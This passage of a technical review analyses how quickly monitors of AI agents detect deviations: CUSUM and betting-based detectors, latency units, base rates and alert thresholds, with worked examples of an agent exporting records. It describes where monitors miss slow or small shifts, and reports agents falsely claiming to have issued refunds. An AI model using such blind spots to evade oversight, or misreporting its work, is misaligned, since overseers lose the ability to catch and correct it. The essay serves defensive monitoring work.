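Published onsets have the same problem. Rath counts drift from when a stability index falls below 0.85. Early in the simulation the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions, so a cut-off of 0.80 would have moved the onset about 31 interactions later. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, uses a cut-off of 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24 at step 1 and 0.64 at step 5, so it had drifted by step 5 under this cut-off, but a cut-off of 0.20 would put the onset at step 1. *ContextEcho* also measured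 only eight positions in each session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near zero at step 5 and had reached 0.68 by step 25, so its onset could be anywhere in between.

It may be more useful to report how large the drift was when the alert came, such as "the agent was reading 18 records per session instead of 10", because this doesn't depend on which day latency is measured from.

### Seconds, steps, tokens or sessions

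Shukla reports latency in seconds, while Felicia and colleagues use steps. Operators need latency in seconds to plan a response, but that figure depends on the speed of the model and its servers. Steps make it easier to compare detectors on different hardware, although one step may read a single record and the next may export 5,000.

Tokens are a suitable unit of latency for monitors that read a language model's output as it is generated. For example, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) measured how many tokens before or after the start of a repetitive loop a monitor fired. Sessions or days are more practical units for drift that happens over weeks.

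Measuring latency in windows can hide much of the delay. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), a paper on industrial control systems, a time to detect of 0 means the alarm came in the first window that fell entirely within the attack. If a monitor used consecutive ten-minute windows, a 0 could mean a delay of 10 to 20 minutes, because the attack might begin just after a window opened.

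Latency can be converted between seconds, steps and sessions if the trace has timestamps, so there is little reason to publish only one. If the damage can be counted, a count such as the number of records exported before the alert is more informative than any of these units.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose nine alerts come after 1 minute and a tenth after 4 hours. The median latency is 1 minute and the mean is about 25 minutes. The mean is useful for estimating total damage, because the two are proportional when harm occurs at a constant rate. The median describes a typical incident. Neither shows how bad the slow cases are, so NHIMG recommends reporting percentiles as well.

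Estimating high percentiles of detection latency reliably requires many incidents. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system where failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. With 22 incidents, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the longest one or two. Wu also notes that the data exclude failures not yet discovered, so the longest delays may exceed 60 days.

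Detectors' records have the same gap, because a missed deviation produces no alert and so has no latency. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested detectors on simple simulated agents that learn by trial and error. The agents' environment changed after 20,000 episodes, and training continued for another 20,000. One detector had a delay of 4,178 episodes but detected the change in only one of three runs. Counting each miss as a delay of 20,000 episodes, the minimum possible, raises the mean to about 14,700.

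Another detector had a mean delay of 52 episodes, but it had already raised about 300 alarms before anything changed, or one every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the average wait for the next one would be 67 episodes, so a delay of 52 is hardly evidence of detection. The researchers' own method took 262 episodes but raised only about eight early alarms, so its later alarm is much better evidence that it was responding to the change.

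Early alarms can also make the average latency negative. In Felicia and colleagues' tests, a detector made up of 847 text patterns fired on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. They treat such alarms as false, which is reasonable for a monitor meant to recognise a harmful act, but some monitors are meant to give advance warning. De Negri and colleagues trained small classifiers on language models' internal activations to predict repetitive loops. For two of three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. To check that this wasn't luck, they compared the classifiers with random alarms at the same false-alarm setting, and the random alarms came before the loop much less often.

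### The share caught in time

Suppose one detector catches 50% of deviations with a mean latency of 2 minutes, and another catches 95% with a mean latency of 6 minutes. If each missed deviation continues for an hour, 100 deviations would run for a total of 50 × 2 + 50 × 60 = 3,100 minutes with the first detector and 95 × 6 + 5 × 60 = 870 minutes with the second, even though the second has three times the mean latency. The first detector gives the lower total only if missed deviations stop by themselves within about 10 minutes.

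The choice also depends on how soon the operator needs the alert. The means alone don't settle this, because they don't show how the latencies are distributed. If the latencies follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, the shares of all deviations caught in time are:

| Time limit | 50% recall, mean 2 minutes | 95% recall, mean 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 32% | 27% |
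| 10 minutes | 50% | 77% |

This share is probably the best single figure to report, because misses and late alerts both lower it. It should always come with the false-positive rate, since a monitor that fires constantly will catch nearly everything in time.

Felicia and colleagues define a similar measure for steps. Their Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected harmful sessions in which the first alert comes at the harmful step or up to three steps later. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all harmful sessions caught in time. On 108 harmful and 108 harmless sessions, the results were:

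| Detector | Recall | Early Intervention Rate | Caught in time, of all harmful sessions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86% | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| Policy constraints | 24% | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Patterns, then a judge for unclear cases | 76% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a judge | 95% | 89% | 85% | 6% |

The text patterns' recall is only 9 percentage points below the judge's, but the patterns caught less than a quarter as many sessions in time. Picking a random step in each session would have given an Early Intervention Rate of 24%, about the same as the patterns achieved. The judge's figures may overstate its performance, because language models wrote the sessions, which the researchers acknowledge are cleaner than production logs.

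Other researchers have adopted parts of this approach. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns after the change. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports recall, false-alarm rate and warning time together, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. Warning time alone would not have shown that one detector caught 82% to 89% of failures on a customer-service benchmark but only 26% to 36% on a web-browsing benchmark, with false-alarm rates of about 9% on both.

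De Negri and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data before measuring latency. This matters because adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results can make almost any detector look fast. The shortest delay theoretically possible also depends on the permitted rate of false alarms.

### Working back from the harm

An operator can derive a target from the most harm it is willing to accept:

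time for detection = acceptable harm / harm per minute − log delivery − review − containment

If the support agent exports 50 records a minute and the company can accept a loss of 1,000, it has 20 minutes to stop the export. Log delivery takes 3 minutes, review 4 and containment 5, which leaves 8 for detection. Those 8 minutes start when the logs arrive, so detection latency measured from onset can be at most 11 minutes.

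Eight minutes is more than enough time for a monitor that keeps a running count. With the support agent's usual baseline and an alert threshold of 4, the limit is 18 records, which an export at 50 records a minute reaches in about 22 seconds.

The other stages deserve as much attention as the detector. The formula should use their slow times, because a target based on averages will fail whenever a stage takes longer than usual. If a night-time review takes 30 minutes instead of 4, the agent exports 1,900 records even with instant detection. And if the agent can export more than 83 records a minute, it can use up the whole allowance during the 12 minutes needed for logs, review and containment.

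Limiting the agent's speed may then be easier than improving the monitor. A cap of 10 records a minute gives the company 100 minutes in total, 88 of them for detection. Revoking access automatically, without a review, also saves time, but then every false alarm interrupts a customer's session.

When harm can't be counted, the target can be based on the point after which agents no longer recover. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the median point of no return comes about five steps after the median decisive error, which suggests a target of less than five steps for similar coding agents. However, the gap varies between runs, and the models are no longer current. No agent recovered after the point of no return, but a person might still have been able to step in. Felicia and colleagues' limit of three steps has a weaker basis. They say it matches the time a person or an automatic switch needs to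 halt an agent, but they cite measurements from a 2000 survey of intrusion detection.

### Daily batches and continuous scoring

A monitor that runs once a day adds an average wait of 12 hours if deviations start at random times, and up to 24 hours in the worst case. At 50 records a minute, a deviating agent would affect 36,000 records during the average wait alone and 72,000 in the worst case. Companies do run monitors this way. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* gives a latency of 12 to 24 hours for Salesforce's batch system.

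Daily batches are good enough for slow drift. If the agent reads half a record more per session each day, a day's delay means an increase of half a record per session. A company could therefore run compute-heavy comparisons overnight and continuously update a few simple counts.

For a fast export, the monitor has to score events as they arrive, or in batches only a few minutes apart. It can do this without slowing the agent down. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses sessions asynchronously, so the agent keeps running while the service examines its logs. However, an action may be complete before the service has analysed it.

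### When an alert can't be fast enough

If the agent can export 5,000 records in one call, a single call can exceed the company's limit of 1,000, and an alert one second later is too late. The same applies to deleting a database that has no backup or emailing a customer's file to a stranger. In these cases, the monitor has to check the action before it runs and be able to block it. NHIMG warns against assuming that a logged violation was blocked. Felicia and colleagues tested all their detectors on proposed actions, because a monitor that needs the result of a destructive action can't prevent it.

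Checking each tool call before it runs slows the agent down, because it has to wait for each verdict. If a check takes 0.6 seconds, roughly what the hosted judges in Advani's tests needed for a trace, checking all 100 of the coding agent's tool calls adds a minute. If it takes 8.4 seconds, like the judge in the LumiMAS tests, it adds 14 minutes. Checking only the five calls that could do irreversible damage reduces the delay to 3 or 42 seconds. Five human approvals at 4 minutes each would add 20 minutes. NHIMG suggests treating such waits as part of the design instead of counting them as detection latency.

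False alarms also do more harm when they block work. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 63% of the coding agent's sessions if it covers all 100 calls in each session, and 5% if it covers five.

Checking an action before it runs removes the delay, but it doesn't improve recall. Dubey expected a judge model to catch 90% of failures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55%. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent had received corrupted data. A newer model might do better, but a company would want to test that before relying on a judge to protect its database.

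Some actions can wait without holding up the rest of the task. If outgoing emails stay in a queue for 20 minutes, the monitor has time to examine the session and cancel them. This works for a monthly report, but less well for a customer waiting for a password reset.

### Containment, and the lack of a standard

No standard or regulator appears to set a numerical detection target for AI agents. NHIMG links latency measurement to general frameworks, such as the US government's Cybersecurity Framework, but quotes no time limit from them. It also says there is no universal standard for timing incidents involving several agents. Some teams measure from the first suspicious action by any agent, and others from the first violation they can attribute to a particular one.

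AWS comes closest to setting a target in its guidance on containment, which recommends isolating an agent "within minutes of detection". The guidance doesn't say how many minutes, and it counts them from the alert, so an operator could meet the target even if a deviation had gone unnoticed for a week.

The guidance is more specific about the order of events. When an anomaly exceeds a severity threshold, an automatic rule starts this sequence:

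1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Attach a policy that denies every action to the agent's role, the identity that holds its permissions in AWS.
3. Notify dependent workflows, so that their circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs) switch them to a safe fallback.

AWS warns against just stopping the agent's process, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. Restoring an isolated agent should require approval from more than one person.

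If the operator saves the evidence first, the agent keeps its access until the copy is done. A two-minute copy gives the support agent time to export another 100 records. An operator with a tight limit might prefer to revoke access first and accept losing some evidence. The deny-all policy covers only AWS permissions, so if the agent has a password for an outside email service, somebody has to revoke that separately.

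AWS recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter. The operator can time these tests from the alert until the agent's next action fails, and use the results to replace the five-minute guess for containment.

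## How much delay does a lower false-alarm rate cost?

Lowering the alert threshold produces earlier alerts but more false alarms. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. A monitor receives a series of observations, such as the number of records the support agent reads in each session. At some unknown time, the distribution of these observations changes. The goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

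Two averages describe how good a rule is. The mean time between false alarms is the average number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. The expected delay is the average detection latency, counted in observations. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note that researchers usually calculate this delay for the worst case, in which the change comes when the earlier observations have left the monitor furthest from an alarm.

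A detector that averages 10,000 sessions between false alarms still has about a 10% chance of raising one within the first 1,000. If deviations are rare, most of its alerts may be false even at this rate.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose an attacker makes the support agent read 12 records per session instead of 10, an increase of one standard deviation. If the monitor scores each session separately and is limited to one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, its threshold has to be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. One in 305 of the altered sessions would cross it.

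The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, combines evidence from successive sessions instead. To detect an increase of one standard deviation, the monitor takes each new z-score, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

| Session | z-score | z − 0.5 | Running total |
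|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. While the agent behaves normally, its z-scores average 0, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 per session and the reset keeps it near zero. After the shift, the z-scores average 1 and the total tends to rise by 0.5 per session. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that later evidence would have to cancel first. The reset also gives the reviewer an estimate of when the shift began, which is the session after the last zero (session 3 here).

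If the data follow a bell curve, subtracting 0.5 is the best choice for this shift, because z − 0.5 is then the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the value is after the shift than before it. Shin and colleagues recount a proof that when both distributions are known, a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same mean time between false alarms.

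The same CUSUM also catches larger shifts, though a little more slowly than one designed for them. When a shift is less than half a standard deviation, the total still tends to fall, so an attacker who reads less than one extra record per session could go undetected for a long time. To catch decreases, the monitor needs a second total that uses −z.

### The logarithm in the price

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved a lower bound on the delay, which CUSUM reaches as false alarms become very rare. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, states it in this form:

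delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / *D*

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change. It measures how much evidence each observation supplies, in units called nats. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations without changing shape, *D* = δ²/2.

With one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, the logarithm is 9.2. A shift of one standard deviation supplies 0.5 nats per session, so the delay is about 18 sessions. The last column below shows the average delay with a separate threshold for each session and the same rate of false alarms:

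| Shift, in standard deviations | *D*, in nats | Delay from the formula | Extra delay for ten times fewer false alarms | Delay when scoring sessions separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 18.4 | 1,560 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 4.6 | 305 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 23 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

CUSUM can reduce false alarms with little added delay. Raising its threshold by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two sessions to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. If each session were scored separately, reducing false alarms tenfold would lengthen that delay from 305 sessions to about 1,830. An operator with 100 agents who wants no more false alarms in total than one agent used to produce needs each monitor to raise them 100 times less often, which adds about nine sessions with CUSUM.

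Smaller shifts do less damage per session but more in total before the alarm. By the formula, the agent reads about 18 extra records before the alarm if the shift is two standard deviations, 37 if it is one, and 74 if it is half a standard deviation.

The formula is only approximate at realistic settings. A refinement by the statistician David Siegmund gives a CUSUM threshold of about 7.4 for one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, and an average delay of 15 sessions instead of 18. So the bound is a good guide to how the delay grows, but a particular monitor's delay can be shorter.

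### From theory to hallucinated text

Itkin tested how close real detectors come to the bound. The detectors had to notice when a language model started to hallucinate, using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, such as the token's probability and whether the text contradicted its source. Itkin set every detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

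| Detector | Average delay among onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 nats per token, which gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of *D* gives 1.6 tokens. Both figures assume independent tokens, and the formula is exact only for very long intervals, whereas 100 tokens is short. I would therefore trust only the order of magnitude.

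The detectors are much worse than the delays of 11 to 13 tokens make them look. Counting each miss as a delay that lasts the rest of the text raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens. The hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens, so many end before the alarm. The false-alarm limit is also loose. The texts average more than 100 tokens, so a text without hallucinations gets about one false alarm. False alarms may cause some of the misses, because Itkin also counts an alarm before the hallucination starts as a miss.

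Improving the score for each token reduced the delay more than accumulating scores did. The recurrent network with CUSUM had a delay 19 tokens shorter than the linear classifier's. Replacing the linear score with decision trees cut about 13 tokens, accumulating the scores cut 4.5, and the recurrent network's use of earlier context cut about 2, though that last reduction could be due to chance.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the recurrent network compressing 33 measurements into one number. That number provides only 0.78 nats of evidence per token instead of 3.5, so the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score can't change this. Itkin also added a signal based on whether repeated answers from the same model contradicted each other, but it didn't reduce the delay. An operator in this position needs signals that better separate normal from abnormal behaviour, since changing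 the threshold only reduces delay by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

### Agents that learn together

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's simulated agents show the same trade-off, though less neatly. One agent sees a target's colour and sends a message, which the other must use to move to the target. Halfway through training, the researchers either changed the colours or redefined the target as the landmark farthest from the original one. Their detector smooths the agents' rewards, measures how much the smoothed value is changing, and compares the last ten results with earlier ones.

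Saberi Khomami and Vassileva varied the weight that the detector gives to the newest change in the smoothed reward. For the change of colours, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Weight on the newest change | Delay | Alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 142 episodes | 44 |
| 0.67 | 262 episodes | 8 |
| 1 | Never detected | 0 |

Reducing early alarms by a factor of five added 120 episodes to the detection delay, and eliminating them made the detector miss the change. Under the formula's assumptions, a monitor eventually detects the change because the evidence keeps growing until it raises an alarm. But this detector compares two short windows, so once both contain only data from after the change, there may be nothing left to detect.

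When the target changed, the delay averaged 251 episodes across three runs, with a standard deviation of 196, so the average is uncertain. The researchers also chose their final settings on the same runs they report for the colour change, which probably makes the detector look better than it is. The early alarms may not be errors in the usual sense, because the agents were still learning before the change and their rewards had no fixed distribution to treat as normal.

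### Why conversation drift is hard to catch

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested whether monitors could detect declining accuracy within a single conversation. In each 100-turn dialogue, the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question at every turn. A program computes the correct answers. Some dialogues become harder at scheduled turns, while others stay equally difficult throughout.

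When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions stayed easy. The monitor therefore had no period of normal behaviour to learn from. Signals that don't require the correct answer were also misleading. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that treats higher similarity as a sign of better performance would miss this decline, whatever rule it used to add up the evidence.

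In a second version, the models received an exact summary of the current state instead of the conversation. This removed the early collapse and left only the scheduled changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports that a CUSUM on average accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o mini, caught 6 of 18 drifts in Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A threshold on logical coherence caught 11 in Llama and 16 in Gemma, but of the 12 dialogues without scheduled changes, it raised alarms in 6 with Llama and 3 with Gemma.

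The CUSUM failed partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. A later version used the individual answers and compared them with the first 30 turns. It caught 14 of the 18 drifts in Llama, but raised alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues without scheduled changes.

Lorden's formula explains much of the rest. A false alarm in 5% of 100-turn dialogues is roughly one per 2,000 turns, and ln(2,000) is 7.6. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, each answer supplies only 0.10 nats, so the delay is about 73 turns, far beyond the study's limit of 33. If accuracy falls to 30%, each answer supplies 0.58 nats and the delay is 13 turns. The study's simulations are consistent with this. A monitor watching a single dialogue reached 80% detection only for drops of about 50 percentage points,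 while the real drifts were 10 to 30 points.

Pooling evidence from several conversations makes smaller drops detectable. The simulated monitor could detect drops of 20 points with six conversations at once, and drops of 10 points with 18. Pooling would help detect a bad software update, which affects every conversation from the same moment, but not an attack on a single session.

Dubey found the same difficulty in moving a monitor between models, this time with agents that call tools. After calibration on Qwen 2.5 7B, Dubey's CUSUM monitor was no better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.89. This sensitivity isn't surprising, since CUSUM adds up every small error in the baseline.

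### Where the assumptions fail

The 18-session figure applies when the operator knows the agent's true mean and standard deviation. A mean estimated from ten sessions is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal z-scores average 0.3 instead of 0, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 7.4 raises a false alarm about every 320 sessions instead of every 10,000. Even with 100 sessions, an estimate that is too low by a typical amount shortens the interval to about 2,800 sessions.

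A moving baseline causes the opposite problem. Suppose the support agent's records jump by one standard deviation and stay there, while the baseline is an exponentially weighted moving average with a weight of 0.25. Without random variation, the z-scores fall from 1 to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on. The CUSUM total peaks at 0.8 and then returns to zero. With a weight of 0.05 it peaks at 3.2, still less than half the threshold of 7.4. The weight would have to be below about 0.02 for the total to reach the threshold, so a CUSUM needs a fixed baseline or a very slow one.

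The steps of an agent's session also depend on each other, because each result influences the next action. If neighbouring z-scores have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, random runs of high values become more common. The long-run variance of their sum triples, and so does the formula's delay for a one-standard-deviation shift, to about 55 observations. But this correction can be badly wrong for fast detectors. In Itkin's experiment, it predicted a delay of 126 tokens, but the actual delay was 11.5 because the detector caught onsets before the correlation had much effect. It is safer to set the threshold by replaying long stretches of normal traces in their original order.

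Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests monitoring how each observation differs from what the history would predict. Dubey's monitor does this, which removes much of the dependence between observations but makes slow changes in an agent's goal hard to detect, because each step is still predictable from the previous ones. The monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five datasets, but every monitor Dubey tested that relied on prediction errors missed slow drift.

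Operators usually don't know what form the change will take either. CUSUM's increments depend on the distribution after the change, so operators have to guess it, and a bad guess can be worse than not accumulating scores. Itkin's simplest CUSUM assumed that all 33 measurements followed independent bell curves. It took 41 tokens to detect the change, longer than the linear classifier that scored each token separately. Dubey keeps a separate total for each of three groups of signals and applies the maximum rule to them.

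Many monitors let old evidence fade over seconds or minutes, so their alarms can depend on how quickly the agent acts. CUSUM instead subtracts a fixed amount per observation. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 debugging runs with different pauses between actions, keeping the actions and errors the same. One monitor added 0.15 for each error, halved its total every 150 seconds and raised an alarm at 0.7. With no pauses, it raised an alarm almost constantly in every run. With pauses of a minute or more, it never raised one.

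A CUSUM that subtracted 0.10 per action raised the same alarms regardless of pauses between actions. However, it fired 26 times in a typical run of only 25 to 59 actions, probably because errors are normal in debugging and occur in more than a tenth of actions. Modgil also tried an alarm that fires only when a total first crosses the threshold and rearms after the total has fallen well below it. This alarm fired at most three times per run, which at least spares the reviewer repeated alerts about the same problem.

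### Betting that something has changed

Betting-based methods, called e-detectors, can limit false alarms without a full description of normal behaviour. Suppose that at most 10% of the support agent's normal sessions contain a tool call blocked by a policy. Before each session, a new imaginary bettor joins with 1 unit of money, and every bettor stakes part of their money on the session containing a blocked call. A session with a blocked call multiplies each bettor's money by 2.8, and a session without one multiplies it by 0.8. At a 10% rate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettors make no profit on average.

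The monitor tracks their combined money:

new total = (old total + 1) × 2.8 or 0.8

The total starts at 0. If the first session has no blocked call and the next three each have one, the totals after the four sessions are 0.8, 5.0, 16.9 and 50.1. The monitor raises an alarm at 10,000.

This threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 sessions between false alarms. While nothing has changed, the bettors' total can't on average exceed the money they have paid in, which is 1 unit per session. So by the time the total reaches 10,000, they have paid in for at least 10,000 sessions on average. The argument doesn't require simulations or data that follow a bell curve. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as, to its authors' knowledge, the first methods to provide such a guarantee for many problems in which the shape of the distribution is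 unknown.

The sessions don't have to be independent, but the bet must stay unprofitable whatever happened in earlier sessions. If the agent retries blocked calls in its next session, a blocked call in one session raises the chance of another in the next above 10%, and the bettors can profit even when nothing is wrong. The operator would have to set odds that account for retries.

The bettors also don't know how large the change will be. If half the sessions now contain a blocked call, their money grows by about 0.40 nats per session and reaches 10,000 after roughly 23 sessions. With multipliers of 5 and 0.56, the ideal ones for that change, they would get there in 18. Shin and colleagues divide the money among bets of different sizes, which keeps the guarantee. With ten sizes, the best bet starts with a tenth of the money, which adds at most 4.5 sessions here.

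Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose points margin doesn't follow a convenient distribution. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before the change was −1 or lower. The detector was set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it flagged the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

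The operator still has to define what is normal, such as "at most 10%". *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses cases in which some distributions are possible both before and after the change, so no such limit separates the two. Its detector tests each distribution that could have produced all the data without a change, and raises an alarm only when the evidence against every one of them is strong enough.

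In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor learn what to bet on. A classifier looks for differences between earlier and more recent texts, and the monitor bets that the next text will resemble the recent ones. The payout depends on how the new text's score compares with those of normal examples in a calibration set. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows very large, but 30 examples were enough in their tests.

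The tests used restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco. In the reviews, the share mentioning the restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest realistic monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, and it found the right question by itself. For the clinical notes, where a model update had changed the whole structure, a monitor based on embeddings was faster. Doctors said the update had improved the notes, so the alarm correctly signalled a change but didn't indicate a fault.

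Zhou and colleagues still assume independent observations and a fixed distribution before the change, so an agent whose normal work evolves will eventually set off their monitor too. Xie points out that such an alarm may invalidate the old calibration, and the operator would then have to rebuild it. For the support agent, that could require another warm-up period of 30 or more sessions.

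## Why are most alerts false, and where should the threshold go?

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions contain a real deviation. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9.5 of these a day on average. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 normal sessions, or about 1,000. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is therefore real, even though both rates sound good.

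The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of sessions that contain a deviation, then:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Even perfect recall would raise true alerts only from 9.5 to 10 a day, and precision would still be about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 9.5 a day, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%.

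People who judge such figures by intuition tend to forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Axelsson concluded that the published false-positive rates of anomaly detectors were several orders of magnitude too high, although the two intrusions a day were his own assumption.

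Published tests of agent monitors hide the problem because they contain so many deviations. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The table shows how precision falls as deviations become rarer, both for the monitor above and for the GPT-4.1 mini judge tested by Felicia and colleagues, which had 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 5.6%:

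| Share of sessions with a deviation | Precision, monitor above | Precision, GPT-4.1 mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 8.1% | 89% | 60% |
| 2% | 66% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Felicia and colleagues use the 8.1% row and call that base rate realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee unethical actions, uses 8%, an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70% at this base rate. A monitor that just meets both limits has a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If only one session in 10,000 contained a deviation, the same monitor's precision would be below 0.3%.

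Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

The same was true of AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, its precision at the same 2% attack rate would be 32% on one benchmark and 5.4% on another. An operator whose agents do a lot of security testing should expect precision closer to the lower figures.

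### A rate needs a unit

The workload from a 1% false-positive rate depends on whether the rate is per tool call, per session or per day. If the 100,000 sessions contain five tool calls each, 1% per call produces about 5,000 false alerts a day, and 1% per session produces 1,000. A monitor with a 1% chance of any false alarm per day produces one roughly every 100 days.

Recall also depends on the unit. If an attack consists of 20 tool calls and the monitor flags one of them, recall is 5% by call and 100% by session. Axelsson noted the related difficulty of deciding how much data a detector must examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion. He avoided it by fixing the unit at ten log records.

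### A review budget or a minimum recall

The easiest way to set a threshold is to start from the reviewers' time. If each review takes 4 minutes, one person can read 120 alerts in eight hours, so the operator flags the 120 highest-scoring sessions of the day.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured what different budgets buy. The task was to find customer-service sessions in which the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that it hadn't done. These made up about 7% of the sessions. A classifier based on word frequencies gave these results:

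| Share of sessions flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Doubling the budget from 10% to 20% finds another 17% of the false claims, but most of the additional alerts are false.

Advani also reports that the best language-model judge found only 13% of the false claims when it flagged 10% of sessions. The published figures imply that false claims made up about 45% of the judge's test set, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them at that flagging rate, which makes the comparison with the classifier misleading. The classifier still has the higher AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, at 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

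A fixed budget produces the same number of alerts however many deviations there are. If an attack hits 500 sessions in one day, the reviewer still sees 120 alerts. On a quiet day with 10 deviations, precision can't exceed about 8%.

The operator can instead require a minimum recall. To catch 80% of deviations, the operator sets the threshold so that 80% of known deviations score above it, and accepts however many alerts result. Estimating recall precisely requires many known deviations. If a monitor catches 16 of 20, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 56% to 94%.

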